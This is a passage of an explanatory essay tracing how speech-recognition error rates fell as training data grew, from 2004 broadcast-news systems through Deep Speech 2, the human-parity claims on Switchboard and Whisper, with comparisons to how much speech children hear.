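More data kept helping. In *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System*, Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues describe how, for a 2004 evaluation, they cut their recogniser's errors by about 22 percent from the year before. The largest contribution came from thousands of hours of broadcasts with transcripts produced in much the same way as Lamel's. This gain is consistent with Moore's line, on which a tenfold increase from 140 hours would remove about a fifth of the errors. Engineers eventually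 collected an amount of speech within Moore's range. According to the University of Zurich, the version of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper that outperformed human listeners was trained on more than 500 years of speech, or about 4.4 million hours.

By then the methods had changed too. Thomas and colleagues' 2019 neural recogniser learned from about 1,300 hours of broadcast news, most of it with captions that software had checked. Its language models learned from 350 million words, roughly a third as many as Lamel's. At 1,300 hours, the unfiltered line gives an error rate of about 17 percent, but the neural system's was 6.5 percent on one test set and 5.9 percent on the other. The recordings were different from those Lamel's group used, which may explain some of the gap. It is still a large improvement for the same amount of speech, which is what Moore had asked for, but one system at one amount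 of data isn't enough to tell whether neural networks made the line steeper or only moved it down.

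## The first deep networks and Deep Speech 2: thousands of transcribed hours

Moore wanted methods that would learn more from each hour of speech, and the first successful deep networks did. By 2012 a network trained on 309 hours of telephone calls had matched an older recogniser trained on 2,000 hours. Even so, three years later the Chinese company Baidu was training on about 12,000 hours.

### A network inside the hidden Markov model

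In the recognisers Moore studied, a mixture model usually scored how well each frame fitted each state of the hidden Markov model. It represented each state's frames as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds and gave a high score to a frame near the middle of a cloud. One recogniser for Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls between strangers, had 9,304 states with 40 clouds each.

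*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reviewed work by research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM that replaced the mixture model with a deep network. The Switchboard version took in a frame together with the five before it and the five after it, passed them through seven layers of 2,048 units, and output the probability of each state given the sound. The hidden Markov model uses the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so the engineers divided each output by how common that state was in the training data. They left the rest of the recogniser unchanged.

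Hinton and colleagues gave two reasons why a network should need less data than a model built from bell-shaped clouds. First, speakers make every sound by moving a few parts of the mouth and throat, so speech occupies only a small, curved region of the possible combinations of measurements. Clouds cover such a region inefficiently, just as it takes very many of them to cover the surface of a sphere, which a short formula describes exactly. Second, each cloud is fitted to only the few frames near it, while most of the training data help to set each connection in a network.

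The results on two sets of test calls, recorded for official evaluations in 2000 and 2003, were:

| Sound model | Hours of training speech | Error rate, 2000 calls (%) | Error rate, 2003 calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 309 | 23.6 | 27.4 |
| Network, one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 309 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| Network, one hidden layer, 11 frames | 309 | 22.4 | 25.7 |
| Network, seven hidden layers, 11 frames | 309 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
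| The same after further refinement | 309 | 16.1 | 18.5 |
| Mixture model with extra processing | 2,000 | 17.1 | 18.6 |

On the 2003 calls the error rate fell by a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, with no additional training speech. Most of the gain came from depth. The older method needed more than six times as much speech to do as well, even though it also adapted to each speaker and went over each recording several times, which the network did not.

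Both systems trained on 309 hours also used other data. Their language model was trained on the transcripts of a further 2,000 hours of calls and on written text. An older recogniser supplied the labels needed to train the network, which gave the state for each frame.

The networks' advantage over mixture models varied with the task. On spoken web searches, a network trained on 24 hours of speech got 30.4 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 36.2 percent for the mixture model. On broadcast news, the advantage was 1.3 percentage points with 50 hours of training speech. With 430 hours it was only 0.5 points, in a variant where the network supplied measurements to a mixture model instead of replacing it. So on broadcast news, at least, the networks helped more when there was less training speech.

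The voice-search engineers also found that, with the methods of 2012, extra speech helped much more if it was transcribed. The network's first round of training, called pretraining, used recordings without transcripts. Adding more untranscribed speech at that stage raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6 to 69.8 percent, while adding the same amount of transcribed speech raised it to 71.7 percent.

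### Deep Speech 2

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a single network, built at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, that replaced the rest of the old design. Its input is a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. At each time step, the network outputs a probability for each letter, the space, the apostrophe and a blank. It uses no pronunciation dictionary or phonemes.

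The best version of Deep Speech 2 has 11 layers and about 100 million adjustable numbers. The first three layers detect local patterns in the spectrogram. The next seven process the recording in both directions, so the network can use what comes before and after a sound to identify it, and the last layer combines the results. The Mandarin version is almost the same, but its possible outputs are about 6,000 characters. The engineers did not have to build in anything about tones, which distinguish words in Mandarin and which some earlier recognisers modelled separately.

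Deep Speech 2 was trained on 11,940 hours of English speech, split into 8 million short recordings with transcripts. About half was people reading aloud, including 5,000 hours that Baidu collected itself. Another 2,300 hours were telephone calls. For Mandarin, there were 9,400 hours.

Some of the transcripts began as rough transcripts of long recordings. Baidu used an earlier network to line up the text with the sound and cut the recordings into pieces of about seven seconds. A filter then removed pieces whose text and sound did not seem to match. This lowered the error rate of the English transcripts from 17 to 5 percent and kept more than half of the pieces.

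The engineers also mixed background noise into 40 percent of the recordings, chosen at random. With less noise, the network did badly on faint speech in loud surroundings, and with too much it became hard to train. The noise made the training examples more varied without more transcription, so the 11,940 hours do not include it.

### How the network learns without knowing where the letters are

Deep Speech 2 learns with connectionist temporal classification, which merges repeated letters and drops blanks to turn frame-by-frame output into text. The method doesn't need transcripts that mark when each letter is spoken.

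Suppose a recording has three frames and its transcript is "no". Partway through training, the network gives these probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five sequences of three symbols reduce to "no". The probability of each is the product of its three entries:

n n o: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126

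n o o: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126

n o –: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036

n – o: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168

– n o: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063

They add up to 0.519, which is the probability the network gives to the correct transcript. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that sum:

loss = −ln(0.519) = 0.66

If the network were certain of "no", the sum would be 1 and the loss 0.

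The five sequences also determine how training changes the network. Four of them start with *n* and together make up 0.456 of the 0.519, or 88 percent, so training pushes the probability of *n* in the first frame up from 0.6 towards 0.88. None of the five starts with *o*, so its probability there falls towards zero. In the middle frame the shares are 36 percent for *n*, 31 for *o* and 32 for the blank, so the three probabilities stay nearly equal. Over millions of recordings, the same letters keep occurring with the same sounds, and the probabilities move closer to 0 or 1.

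The number of sequences grows very fast. A five-letter word without double letters has about 29 billion over 50 frames, or half a second. The computer works through the frames in order and adds together the probabilities of the partial sequences that have reached the same letter, rather than listing every sequence. The work therefore grows only in proportion to the recording's length times the transcript's length.

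Each additional frame multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so long recordings have a higher loss and can destabilize a network early in training. The Baidu engineers therefore trained on the recordings from shortest to longest in the first pass through the data, and in random order after that. This lowered the error rate from 9.78 to 9.52 percent on Baidu's development recordings, which were mostly read speech.

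### The part that came from text

Having learned from millions of transcripts, the network could often spell correctly and choose between words that sound alike. It still did much better with a separate language model, which learned from 250 million lines of text from the web. To choose a transcript, the system looks for the one with the highest value of

log P(letters | sound) + α × log P(words) + β × number of words

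The engineers chose α and β by testing different values on separate recordings. The last term corrects for the language model's tendency to give higher scores to transcripts with too few words.

Adding the language model lowered the error rate of a nine-layer network on the development recordings from 14.93 to 9.52 percent. A shallower network improved more, from 27.79 to 14.39 percent, which suggests that deeper networks learn more about word sequences from the transcripts themselves. In Mandarin, the language model helped the nine-layer network less, lowering its character error rate from 7.55 to 5.81 percent.

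### Errors against hours, again

Amodei and colleagues also trained the same network on random samples of their English data, which gives a curve of the kind Moore had lacked for large amounts of speech:

| Hours of training speech | Error rate, mostly read speech (%) | Error rate, noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
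| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Increasing the transcribed speech from 1,200 to 12,000 hours reduced error on the mostly read speech by 5.3 points. Removing the nine-layer network's language model, which was trained on web text, increased error by 5.4 points. By this rough measure, the web text reduced error about as much as nine tenths of the transcribed speech did.

The networks also gained more from additional speech than the older recognisers had. In the unfiltered results from Lamel's group that Moore used, ten times as much speech cut an error rate of between 20 and 30 percent by 4.3 points, or about 17 percent of the errors. Here it removed 39 percent. The test recordings differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large probably reflects the method. This greater gain helps to explain why engineers collected more speech even though the networks needed less of it to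 reach a given error rate.

If each tenfold increase in data removes the same share of the errors, no amount of data would bring the error rate to zero, the endpoint Moore had extrapolated to. If the trend between 1,200 and 12,000 hours continued, the error rate would reach 3 percent, roughly what the best human transcribers managed on broadcast news, at about 1.6 million hours. Extending only the last doubling, which brought a smaller gain, gives about 5.6 million. Both figures fall within the range Moore had proposed twelve years earlier. Neither is a reliable forecast, since the network stayed the same size throughout. In a separate test on the full data, enlarging a similar network from 18 million to 100 million adjustable numbers lowered the error rate from 10.59 to 7.78 percent.

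Amodei and colleagues suspected that variety mattered as much as hours, and that more speakers, rooms and microphones would have helped more than a larger random sample of the same recordings. They did not have the information about their recordings to test this. The results on accents and noise fit the suspicion:

| Test recordings | Deep Speech 2 errors (%) | Human errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences, 1992 test | 3.60 | 5.03 |
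| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish, Australian and similar accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Newspaper sentences read in buses, cafés and streets | 21.79 | 11.84 |

The human figures come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the engineers kept the better result. These workers were not especially careful listeners. Volunteers in the 1996 tests of human listening made only 2.2 percent errors on read business news, even with misspellings counted. The machine's lead on newspaper sentences is therefore little evidence that it has passed the limits of human hearing. Its deficit in noise is more informative, because even hurried workers made about half as many errors as the machine did.

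### Parity on the telephone

The best-known claim that machines had caught up with people came a year later and concerned Switchboard. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that error rates on this kind of speech fell from 19.3 percent for Cambridge University's recogniser in 2000 to 8.0 percent for IBM's in 2015. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had caught up with professional transcribers, and its revised report of February 2017 gives error rates of 5.8 percent for the machine and 5.9 percent for the people. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) also reports a slightly lower error rate for the machine on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, with 11.0 percent against 11.3 percent for the people.

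Microsoft's system combined several networks trained on about 2,000 hours of calls. Its results can be compared with those from 2012 because both systems were tested on the same Switchboard calls from 2000. The 2012 network, trained on roughly 300 hours of speech, had an error rate of 16.1 percent. One of Microsoft's networks, trained on the same amount of speech but using better language models, had an error rate of 7.7 percent. Training that network on 2,000 hours lowered the rate to 6.6 percent. Four years of better methods and more text thus reduced the error rate by 8.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for the additional 1,700 hours of speech.

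To measure human performance, Xiong and colleagues added the test recordings to the weekly work a transcription company did for Microsoft, without telling anyone. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. Like the machine, the transcribers heard short segments from one side of the call. This measured how professionals perform in their ordinary work, as Microsoft intended.

IBM's researchers found 5.9 percent suspiciously high and repeated the measurement with a different company. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, describe three transcribers with good records, who knew about the experiment and learned the conventions of the official transcripts beforehand. They spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech, and a fourth person checked their work. IBM also reported its own new recogniser:

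| | Switchboard errors (%) | CallHome errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3 to 6.1 | 6.9 to 8.7 |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1 to 5.6 | 6.8 to 7.8 |
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5 | 10.3 |

IBM took its best transcriber's error rate of 5.1 percent as the human figure and concluded that machines had not reached parity. That choice favours the humans, because the researchers picked the transcriber after seeing the test scores. The three transcribers averaged 5.3 percent after checking. Whether machines have reached parity on Switchboard therefore depends on whose transcribers are used and how much time they get. Microsoft's recogniser and its transcribers differed by about 21 words in a two-hour test, and Stolcke and Droppo, two members of the Microsoft team,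 confirmed that the difference was not statistically significant.

On CallHome the choice of transcriber matters much less. Before any checking, the worst of IBM's three transcribers had an error rate of 8.7 percent, while both machines were above 10 percent. Microsoft's transcribers did poorly there mostly because they left words out. They dropped "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber dropped it 20 times. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers benefited from hearing the whole conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking.

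Saon and colleagues blamed the machine's trouble on its training data, which was almost entirely calls between strangers. They had trained their system on 1,960 hours of those calls and 15 hours of CallHome. They also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings, so the networks might have memorised their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on Microsoft's system. Its error rate was 7.5 percent on the four new speakers and 5.9 percent on the others, but human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, had nearly the same gap, at 7.7 and 6.0 percent. The four new speakers were probably harder to understand, though four is too few to rule out some memorising.

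The machine's mistakes also resembled human ones. At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors a correct transcript beside a human and a machine version, both with errors, and asked which one a person had written. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53 percent, hardly better than guessing. The clearest difference was that the recogniser often mistook "uh" for "uh-huh", which people rarely do. People say "uh" when they want to keep talking and "uh-huh" when they want the other person to continue.

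### Fourteen times a child's speech

By the time of the parity claims, cognitive scientists could compare a working speech recognizer with a child. Dupoux concluded that Deep Speech 2 needed about 14 times more speech and 240 times more words than people address to a Mayan child by the age of four. The first ratio compares about 10,000 hours of speech with the child's 700, and the second implies about 2 billion words of text against the child's 8 million.

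The 700 hours are the total after three years, and four years give about 940. Deep Speech 2 used 11,940 hours rather than 10,000. These corrections change the ratio only slightly, to 13.

Counting overheard speech as well, which is the fairer comparison for a recogniser, changes a good deal more. Multiplying Dupoux's yearly rates by four gives:

| Child | Hours by age four, speech to the child | Deep Speech 2's hours as a multiple | Hours by age four, all speech | Deep Speech 2's hours as a multiple |
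|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucatec Maya, 6 families | 940 | 13 | 2,000 | 6 |
| One Dutch child | 560 | 21 | 3,700 | 3 |
| Hart and Risley's best-off group | 3,100 | 4 | 4,900 | 2.4 |
| Chicago, 6 families | 4,900 | 2.4 | 8,100 | 1.5 |

The Chicago figures are probably too high, but even without them the multiple for all speech is between about 2 and 6. A multiple of 14 applies only to a child who hears little and learns nothing from other people's conversations. The lowest estimate for the Tsimane, however, gives a multiple of more than 50.

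By comparison, the ratio for words remains large. If the Maya child's total includes overheard speech, it rises to 18 million words by age four, and the machine's text is still about 110 times as much. For the Chicago children the multiple is 27. But the system uses the text only to choose between candidate transcripts, while the child has to learn what words mean from hearing them.

Transcripts, however, gave the machine an advantage that children lack. Each of its 8 million recordings came with the correct text, and training repeated the whole set up to 20 times. Dupoux compares this to a caricature of nineteenth-century schooling, in which a pupil drills inputs and responses until they match. Children have other help, such as seeing what people are talking about and getting a reply when they speak. Nobody knows how to convert the transcripts or the children's help into hours of speech,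 so the ratio leaves both out.

Dupoux also wrote that Deep Speech 2 "requires" this much speech, but the system would have worked with less, though not as well. Based on the curve above, a network trained on the Maya child's 940 hours would have an error rate of about 15 percent on mostly read speech and 25 percent in noise, while still using its language model. No one knows whether a four-year-old would do better. Four-year-olds follow everyday talk in a noisy house, but they cannot take the test because they know far fewer words than a newspaper uses and cannot write them down.

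The comparison also depends on the machine. Microsoft's recogniser, which matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, was trained on about 2,000 hours of speech, the same as the Maya child's total by age four. But it had transcripts for all of those hours, and about 350 million words of text, 19 times as many as the child had heard. It was also specialised for telephone calls between American strangers. Its error rate nearly doubled on calls between friends and family, who make up most of the people around a small child.

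## Whisper: hundreds of thousands of hours, tested against human listeners

Microsoft's 2017 recogniser matched professional transcribers on calls between strangers, but it made many more errors than careful transcribers on calls between friends. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a recogniser meant to work on any kind of recording without further training on that kind. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its training on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had captions, or four to five lifetimes of listening by Moore's count. A later version, large-v3, was trained on about five million hours and outperformed human listeners in most conditions of a 2024 experiment.

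### Captions from the web

Until then, collections of labelled speech had been small because transcription was expensive. A typical academic collection held about 1,000 hours, and one project that merged seven collections reached 5,140. OpenAI's engineers instead gathered audio that other people had already captioned for other purposes. Nobody had checked these captions, which is why the paper calls the method weak supervision.

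About 438,000 of the hours were English speech with English captions. Another 117,000 were speech in 96 other languages with captions in the same language, and 125,000 were non-English speech with English captions, from which Whisper learned to translate.

Many captions on the internet come from older recognisers, and a network that learns from them picks up their mistakes. The engineers therefore removed captions that showed signs of machine output, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. Another program identified the language of each recording. If the captions were in a different language, the engineers dropped the pair, unless the captions were in English, in which case they used it as a translation example. They also removed near-duplicate texts.

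They then cut the audio into 30-second pieces, each paired with the captions that fell inside it. They kept some pieces without speech so that the network would learn when to write nothing. After training a first model, they measured its errors on each source of training data and inspected the sources by hand, starting with large sources that had high error rates. They found captions that covered only part of the speech, captions out of sync with the audio, and machine-made captions that the first filters had missed.

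The collection still contained some bad data. It had 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech with English captions, more than for French or Spanish, but most of this was English speech that the language program had misidentified. Because many captions name the speaker, early versions of Whisper also added speakers' names to transcripts, and these were almost always wrong. The engineers fixed this with a short extra round of training on captions without names.

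### From thirty seconds of sound to text

Whisper has two networks, an encoder and a decoder, trained together. Both are transformers, a design in which the network learns how much weight each position in a sequence should give to the others. The encoder takes 30 seconds of sound as 3,000 frames and turns them into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. The decoder writes the text one piece at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's output and the text so far to give a probability to every possible next piece.

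Training raises the probability of the piece that actually comes next in the caption. If the decoder gives the correct three pieces of a short caption probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the loss is

−ln(0.9) − ln(0.6) − ln(0.8) = 0.11 + 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.84

Whisper's decoder learns which parts of the recording to use as it learns to predict the caption. Deep Speech 2 instead links the text to the sound through a rule about repeated letters and blanks.

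The decoder begins each transcript with a few markers that indicate the language, whether to transcribe or translate, and whether to add timestamps, so one network can do several jobs. The network can also use the transcript of the previous 30 seconds, which helps it recognize words that are ambiguous from the audio alone.

Whisper had no separate language model trained on other text, so its audio and captions were all its training data. This makes it easier to compare with a person than earlier recognisers were. At Moore's rate of 120 words a minute, the English part comes to about three billion words, which would take an adult about 225 years to hear. Whisper was trained on the whole collection only two or three times, whereas Baidu's engineers had repeated their data up to 20 times.

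### Tests on unfamiliar recordings

In 2015 Baidu's system had an error rate of 5.3 percent on clear audiobooks, compared with 5.8 percent for people, and its engineers saw little room for a general system to improve on clearly read speech without specialising in it. By 2021 the best error rate on clear audiobooks had fallen to 1.4 percent, but recognisers trained on audiobooks still did much worse than people on other kinds of speech.

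Radford and colleagues suspected that the tests had measured two different abilities. A person who transcribes audiobooks for a study has had little or no practice on those recordings, while the recogniser has usually trained on hundreds of hours from the same collection. To put the machine in the person's position, they tested Whisper on standard collections without training on any of them. They compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0, a network from Meta whose final training used 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks:

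| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 errors (%) | Whisper errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Newspaper sentences | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Switchboard calls | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| CallHome calls | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Average of 13 collections, without the clear audiobooks | 29.3 | 12.8 |

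The two systems are equal on audiobooks, and elsewhere Whisper makes about half as many errors. The smallest Whisper model, with only 39 million adjustable numbers, gets 6.7 percent of the words in clear audiobooks wrong, a much weaker score than that of the best recognisers trained on audiobooks. It still roughly matches them on the other collections because it was trained on more varied speech.

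Specialised training still gives lower error rates on the kind of recordings it covers. Microsoft's recogniser, trained on about 2,000 hours of telephone calls, had an error rate of 5.8 percent on Switchboard, less than half Whisper's. The scoring rules differ a little, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

To compare Whisper with people, its engineers paid five companies to transcribe 25 recordings, including broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings. Four companies used only human transcribers, and their error rate was a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers software to help them, and its error rate was 1.15 points lower than Whisper's. The sample is small, but it covers more kinds of speech than the parity tests of 2017, and the recordings were equally new to the transcribers and to Whisper.

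### What more hours bought

To see how much the size of the collection mattered, the engineers trained the same medium-sized model, with 769 million adjustable numbers, on random fractions of it. The table gives its error rates on 12 English collections and on a set of sentences read in many languages. The hours of English are estimates that assume each fraction had the same mix of languages as the whole:

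| Hours of training audio | Of which English, about | Errors, English (%) | Errors, many languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 2,200 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 6,811 | 4,400 | 19.6 | 72.7 |
| 13,621 | 8,800 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 17,500 | 12.3 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 35,000 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 438,000 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

In English, the first doubling of the training hours removed 36 percent of the errors, and the next three removed 27, 15 and 11 percent of those remaining. The last step multiplied the hours by 12.5 but removed only 9 percent, or less than 3 percent per doubling. Across multiple languages, each of the first four doublings removed about a fifth of the remaining errors, and the last step removed about 6 percent per doubling.

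The top row shows that this method makes poor use of small amounts of speech. Trained on about 2,200 hours of English, the model got nearly a third of the words wrong. Microsoft's recogniser matched professional transcribers on telephone calls after training on about as much speech, but it had a separate language model and only one kind of call to learn. Whisper had to learn spelling, punctuation and many kinds of recording from the captions alone.

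Radford and colleagues suggest that the error rate may have flattened because recognition is close to the limit set by unclear speech and mistakes in the reference transcripts, or because the model was too small, or trained too briefly, to use all the hours of audio. The professional transcribers' narrow lead and the small gains from larger Whisper models both support a limit for English. But a limit set by human ability can't explain why the error rate across many languages also flattened, at 29 percent.

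Later results suggest that Whisper had not reached the limit in English either. *Sommelier* (2026) reports that combining the transcripts of Whisper large-v3 and two other recognisers by a vote on each word lowered the error rate on audiobooks and TED talks from large-v3's 6.26 percent to 3.92 percent. Existing systems could therefore correct more than a third of large-v3's errors from the same recordings, and the gain was greatest where the sound was faint or had music behind it.

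### Languages with few hours

Whisper's training data ranged from hundreds of thousands of hours for English to very little for some languages, so the engineers could compare languages as well as fractions of the data. Those with more hours had lower error rates, and the number of hours accounted for 83 percent of the variation when both quantities were on logarithmic scales. Their fitted line implies that the error rate halves for every sixteenfold increase in hours:

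error rate = constant × hours^(−1/4)

If the recogniser gets 40 percent of the words wrong in a language with 100 hours of training data, the error rate must halve three times to reach 5 percent. Each halving takes 16 times the hours, so three take 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 times as many, or about 410,000. At this rate, a tenfold increase in data removes 44 percent of the errors, close to the 39 percent in Baidu's experiment with English.

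The line compares different languages, so it mixes the effect of hours with other differences between them. Whisper did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than their hours predicted. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) reports 23,446 hours of Chinese speech with Chinese captions, far more than a child hears. Most of the training data was in Indo-European languages, and Radford and colleagues suggest that less of what Whisper learned from those carries over to unrelated languages. They also mention differences in data quality and the way the system splits unfamiliar scripts into pieces as possible causes.

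### Five million hours, mostly transcribed by machine

For large-v3, released in 2023, OpenAI increased the training audio more than sevenfold. *CONVEXLLM* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a new system built on the large-v3 encoder, gives the total as one million hours with web captions and four million with machine-generated transcripts, so four fifths of the "labelled" speech had no human transcript.

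In 2022 Whisper's engineers took care to filter out machine transcripts, because those came from older and weaker recognisers. Once the best available recogniser was nearly as accurate as a professional transcriber, its output was a cheaper label than a caption and often a more faithful one. Training on this output can also pass on mistakes, because a recogniser that learns only from another's transcripts can't correct a name that the other always misspells. Developers now label training speech by a vote among several recognisers, which reduces the problem if they make different mistakes.

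Large-v3 learned from five million hours of audio, which is about 570 years of continuous sound. Moore estimates that a person of 25 has heard some 40,000 hours of speech, so large-v3 learned from about 125 times as much. The multiple is smaller for English alone, because the training audio covers many languages.

### Listeners and recognisers in noise

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native speakers of British English against wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper in base and large sizes. They mixed recorded sentences with either speech-shaped noise or pub noise at several strengths. Speech-shaped noise is a steady hiss with the same average balance of low and high frequencies as a voice, while pub noise has the changing chatter and clatter of a crowded room. The speaker wore a cotton face mask in some recordings. The sentences had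 no context, and their early words gave little help in guessing the later ones.

People did better than every system except Whisper large-v3. That model did significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level. The result held with and without the mask. Because the words were hard to predict, the model's lead probably comes more from how it uses the sound than from predicting common phrases.

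Eleanor Chodroff, one of the two experimenters, told the University of Zurich that people reach this performance after a few years. The university attributes the machine's success to its training hours. It says the default Whisper, which did worse than the listeners, was trained on more than 75 years of speech, and large-v3 on more than 500. But the models also differ in size. Whisper's base model has 74 million adjustable numbers and its large model has 1,550 million, about 21 times as many, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the extra speech.

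The listeners and the machines also made different errors. When people could not make out a sentence, they tended to write a fragment, which was nearly always grammatical. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. Whisper usually produced a complete, grammatical sentence with wrong words in the parts it had missed.

Guessing at unclear words can improve Whisper's score, because the word error rate counts a wrong word the same as a missing one and some guesses are right. Listeners who write only the words they are sure of don't get this benefit. The difference could account for some of Whisper's lead over them, but it is unlikely to explain a lead in nearly every condition.

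*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* compared four recognisers with human listeners on noisy recordings of people speaking a second language. Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners, but its answers differed greatly from theirs, especially in the strongest noise. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), Whisper and Nvidia's recogniser Parakeet were more accurate than human transcribers on all the noisy recordings and on copies that software had cleaned of noise. Both people and machines recognised fewer words in the cleaned copies.

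A comparison at Stanford was less favourable to the machines. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* reports that modern recognisers, developed with millions of hours of mostly untranscribed speech, range from normal to mildly impaired compared with human listeners. Audiologists grade patients in these terms, usually by finding how loud speech must be, relative to the noise, for the patient to repeat half of it correctly.

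*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compares 29 paid listeners with Google's recogniser and two versions of Whisper on spoken New Jersey licence plates, using the kind of damaged audio that emergency radios produce. The listeners generally did better than all three systems. A licence plate is a random string of letters and digits with no words or grammar, and little of the caption text that Whisper learned from looks like that. Even the unpredictable sentences in the British experiment were English sentences, so the decoder's knowledge of grammar may have helped there after all.

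### Sentences nobody spoke

Whisper's decoder always gives some piece of text the highest probability, even when the sound contains no information. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues examined transcripts for passages with no basis in the recording. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they found such passages in about 1.4 percent of recordings. In 38 percent of these cases the added text was harmful, for example by describing violence or attributing a statement to the wrong source. Long pauses were a main cause. *Sommelier* also reports strings of repeated words in large-v3's output, such as "Yeah" three times in a row.

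These added sentences barely change the error rate. If one 150-word recording in seventy contains an extra ten-word sentence, the error rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points. A reader of the transcript can't tell which sentence was added, because it is fluent and grammatical. A human transcriber would not add a sentence during a long pause.

Whisper does the same with unfamiliar names. In a recording from *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, a speaker uses one name twice in a sentence. Three successive versions of Whisper's large model, run with different language settings, wrote it as "Niu Hsila", "Nehuseela", "Ni hui hila", "nǐ hù xī lè" and "Nihusila". When the name appears twice in one transcript, it is spelled the same way both times because the decoder uses its earlier text. Nothing carries over to the next recording, because the network's adjustable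 numbers stay fixed after training.

### Moore's forecast, twenty years later

Moore estimated in 2003 that a recogniser would need 600,000 to 10 million hours of speech to match a person. Whisper's 680,000 hours and large-v3's five million both fall in that range, and these are the systems that came level with professional transcribers on mixed recordings and with listeners in noise. Moore's main line, fitted to results from 8 to 140 hours, even gives a reasonable error rate for Whisper:

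30.3 − 4.34 × log₁₀(438,000) = 5.8 percent

Whisper gets 3.9 percent of the words wrong on newspaper sentences and 4.0 percent on TED talks.

The agreement is partly luck, because Moore's line came from broadcast news. On harder material, Whisper's error rates are far above the line, at 17.6 percent on calls between friends and 36.4 percent on meetings recorded from a distance. On broadcast news itself, the line reaches the error rates of Thomas and colleagues' neural recogniser only at 300,000 to 420,000 hours. That is more than 200 times as much speech as their recogniser was trained on, ignoring the difference between the test recordings.

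The curve also flattened, whereas Moore had drawn a straight line. Whisper's English error rate fell by almost 20 points during the first sixteenfold increase in training data and by one point during the next 12.5-fold increase. At the rate of that last step, reaching an average error rate of 5 percent would take about 160 billion hours of audio. Other recognisers have since come close to that average on a similar mix of English tests with tens of millions of hours at most, because their designers also changed the networks and added language models. Extrapolating from one system's results, as Moore did, is therefore a poor way to predict the next system's.

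Training on millions of hours of speech has let a single system handle many kinds of recording. On one kind, such as telephone calls between strangers, 2,000 transcribed hours and a good language model were enough to match professional transcribers. For a system that works on podcasts, accents, meetings and noisy rooms without further training, developers have used hundreds of times more. A ten-year-old copes with most of that variety after hearing about 10,000 hours. Moore was therefore right about how much more speech machines would need than people, though developers did train them on that much, which Moore had thought impractical.

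### Recognisers at the end of 2026

Training sets have grown well past Moore's upper figure. The sound encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR learned from about 40 million hours with machine transcripts, and speech-capable language models, which can answer spoken questions as well as transcribe them, have gone further still. Hsu and colleagues list the audio that developers report for several of these models, and tested their error rates on audiobooks:

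| Model (developer) | Reported hours of training audio | Errors, clear audiobooks (%) | Errors, harder audiobooks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 4,400 | 2.25 | 5.24 |
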